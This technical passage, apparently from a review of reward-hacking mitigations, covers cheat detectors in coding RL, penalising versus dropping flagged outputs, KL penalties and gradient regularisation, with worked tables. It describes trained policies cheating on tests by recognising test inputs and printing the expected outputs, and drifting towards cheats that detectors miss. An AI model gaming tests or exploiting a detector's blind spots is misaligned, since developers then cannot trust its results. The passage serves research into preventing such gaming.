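A weak penalty fails even if the detector is accurate. In training with an earlier version of the HACKTRACE detector, with λ = 0.5 and some problems whose visible tests no honest program could pass, 94.8 per cent of passing programs were cheats over steps 140 to 240. The detector's AUC on the policy's own programs rounded to 1.00. A typical cheat scored 0.88, so it still earned 1 − 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.56, while a failed attempt earned about −0.08. The cheating persisted because the penalty was too small to make failure preferable, as in the case described earlier, and not because the policy exploited the estimator.

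The prompts also encouraged cheating by stating that a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs counts as a success. When Jiang and colleagues removed this permission, the untrained model's cheating rate fell from 22 to 0.9 per cent. The experiments therefore test detectors under unusually strong pressure to cheat. They also cover only one model and at most 360 training steps.

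### Penalising a flagged output or dropping it

A developer can drop a flagged output from the update, as MCVL drops suspicious experience, instead of penalising it. Dropping and penalising create different incentives. Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at a problem, of which two are honest successes, two are cheats that pass, and four are failures. A pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, and the update reinforces each attempt in proportion to its reward minus the group's average reward. A penalty of 2 reduces a detected cheat's reward from 1 to −1.

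| Attempt | No detector | Penalty, both cheats caught | Dropping, both caught | Penalty, one missed | Dropping, one missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | +0.50 | +1.00 | +0.67 | +0.75 | +0.57 |
| Caught cheat | – | −1.00 | 0 | −1.25 | 0 |
| Missed cheat | +0.50 | – | – | +0.75 | +0.57 |
| Failure | −0.50 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.43 |

A penalty makes cheating less likely. Dropping a cheating attempt from the update only removes its reward, so nothing directly discourages cheating. The update still discourages failed attempts, which makes cheating more likely relative to failing. If a harmless habit often accompanies cheating, dropping the cheating attempts does not discourage that habit in other attempts either.

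When the detector misses one cheat, the penalty still discourages cheating overall, because −1.25 and +0.75 sum to −0.50. With dropping, the sum is +0.57. As with the gate against leaks, the result depends on the detection rate and the size of the penalty, which can be increased, whereas dropping has no equivalent setting. If the detector catches 90 per cent of cheats, a penalty of 1 leaves cheating slightly better than failing, and a penalty of 2 makes it much worse.

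When the detector wrongly flags an honest solution, a penalty teaches the policy to avoid that solution, while dropping it only wastes the sample. But if the detector flags many honest attempts, dropping them leaves a small batch in which a few missed cheats can dominate the update.

Coding experiments with small language models fit this account. With a perfect detector, both penalties and dropping nearly eliminated cheating without reducing coding ability. As the detector became less accurate, cheating took over in fewer runs with penalties than with dropping, but penalties reduced coding ability somewhat more.

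Both methods fully reward a cheat that the detector misses, so if the detector consistently misses one kind of cheat, they move the policy towards it. A larger penalty on caught cheats strengthens the preference for missed ones. Researchers who trained language models against a lie detector in 2025 found that the models were more likely to be honest when the detector caught most lies and the policy stayed close to its starting model.

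### What a KL penalty preserves

The usual way to keep a language model close to its starting point is to subtract β times the KL divergence from its reward. If π_ref is the starting model and r(y) is the estimated reward of answer y, the best policy under this penalty is:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) e^{r(y)/β}

Two answers with the same estimated reward therefore keep the relative probability they had in the starting model. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) applies this known result to automatic checkers that accept some wrong answers. For each prompt, the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong is the same at the optimum as in the starting model, for any value of β.

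Suppose a checker gives 1 to accepted answers and 0 to the rest:

| Answer | Starting model | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 22.5% | 83.3% |
| Wrong but accepted | 2% | 4.5% | 16.7% |
| Rejected | 88% | 73.0% | under 0.1% |

In every column, one in six accepted answers is wrong. A stronger penalty reduces the number of wrong accepted answers only by reducing the number of correct ones in the same proportion. If the estimator scores the wrong answer higher than the correct one, the ratio of wrong to correct answers changes too. With a score difference of 0.5, the wrong answer's probability relative to the correct one rises 1.6-fold at β = 1 and 148-fold at β = 0.1. The same formula applies to a learned cost, with −λĈ in place of the reward, so a harmful answer becomes more likely relative to a harmless one whenever its estimated cost is lower.

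Real training takes many small steps and need not end at this optimum. Li and colleagues trained a very small network on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that also accepted one chosen wrong answer to each. Before training, about 13 per cent of accepted answers were wrong. Training reduced this share to 2.5 per cent when each problem had a different accepted wrong answer. When all 64 problems had the same one, the share after training was 16 per cent, with a standard error of 5 percentage points, so there was no clear change. At the next higher learning rate tested, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

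The difference has been attributed to parameters that all the problems share. Training on a problem where the wrong answer is accepted makes that answer more likely on all of them, while training on a problem where it is rejected makes it less likely. By the same reasoning, a cost model that overlooks harm in technical language on thousands of prompts would be more dangerous than one that makes as many unrelated mistakes, though average error on a test set would not distinguish them.

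The coding experiments also give reason not to rely on a KL penalty alone. About 40 per cent of the passing programs that Jiang and colleagues collected from the untrained model on read-only tests were cheats. Training without a detector raised the share to at least 85 per cent, even with a KL penalty at β = 0.1. The two figures come from different mixes of problems, but the rise is so large that the penalty probably did not preserve the original share.

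### When staying close costs accuracy

A KL penalty discourages every change from the starting model, including improvements. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured this cost on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with either an exact check of the final answer or a score from a small language model that could see the correct answer. Both versions also rewarded the right format. The table gives accuracy on test problems:

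| Method | 0.5 billion, exact check | 1.5 billion, exact check | 0.5 billion, judge | 1.5 billion, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the exact check, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's performance by about 8 percentage points. The standard deviation over three runs was at most 1.2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The larger model lost only half a point. With the judge, training the larger model without regularisation destroyed its mathematical ability, and the KL penalty prevented this. Whether the penalty is worth using therefore depends on how easily a policy can exploit the reward, which a developer may not know in advance.

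### Gradient regularisation

Gradient regularisation, the last row of the table, lets the policy move far from its starting point but steers it away from places where the estimated reward changes abruptly. With J for the average estimated reward and φ for the policy's parameters, training maximises:

J(φ) − γ‖∇J(φ)‖²

The second term is the squared length of the gradient, and γ sets its weight. For example, two peaks can have equal height but curvatures of 100 and 1. At a distance of 0.1 from the top, their slopes are 10 and 0.1, so the penalties are 100γ and 0.01γ. At the exact top both slopes are zero, so the penalties differ only because small random updates keep the policy moving around the top.

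Ackermann and colleagues argue that sharp peaks often come from errors in the estimator. They assume that similar answers have similar true rewards. If the estimate changes much more between two similar answers than the true reward possibly could, it must be wrong about at least one of them. They prove that a policy which often produces such pairs makes the reward model less accurate at predicting preferences. Let P be the probability of a pair whose estimates differ by more than K, and let D be the largest possible difference in true reward, smaller than K. The reward model's loss then exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at least:

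2(σ(K) − σ(D))² P

For K = 3, D = 0.5 and P = 0.1, this is about 0.02.

The penalty requires a second gradient calculation. The algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again on the same answers, and uses the change to estimate how to make the gradient smaller. In one experiment, this lengthened an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

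The method also did well with a learned reward model. The table shows how often a language model preferred the trained policy's answer to a reference answer in a chat task:

| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

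GPT-4.1-Nano supplied both the preferences used to train the reward model and the final judgements. The comparison can therefore show where the policy exploited the reward model's errors in predicting those preferences, but not where GPT-4.1-Nano's own judgements were wrong. The mathematics results are stronger evidence because an exact check measured the outcome.

Another experiment directly tested the link between gradient size and reward-model accuracy. It used a summarisation task, with a larger reward model standing in for human judgement, and periodically reset the KL penalty's reference model to the current policy. After each reset, the gradient grew and then shrank, and as it shrank the training reward model became more accurate on the policy's answers. With resets, a 1-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries 78.1 per cent of the time, compared with 62.2 per cent under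 a fixed KL penalty. Weaker fixed penalties did not match the resets, so the benefit did not come simply from letting the policy move further.

The theory assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, but language models choose discrete tokens, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two answers. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem doesn't need such a distance, but it does require the policy to stay within the reference policy's behaviour. All the experiments with gradient regularisation used rewards, so its effect on a cost budget is unknown.

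Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method can favour a region where the estimate is flat but wrong, though they did not see this in their experiments. A cost model that failed to detect harm in any technical answer could produce such a region, because changing one technical answer into another would barely affect the estimate. The gradient there would be small, so gradient regularisation would not push the policy away from those answers.
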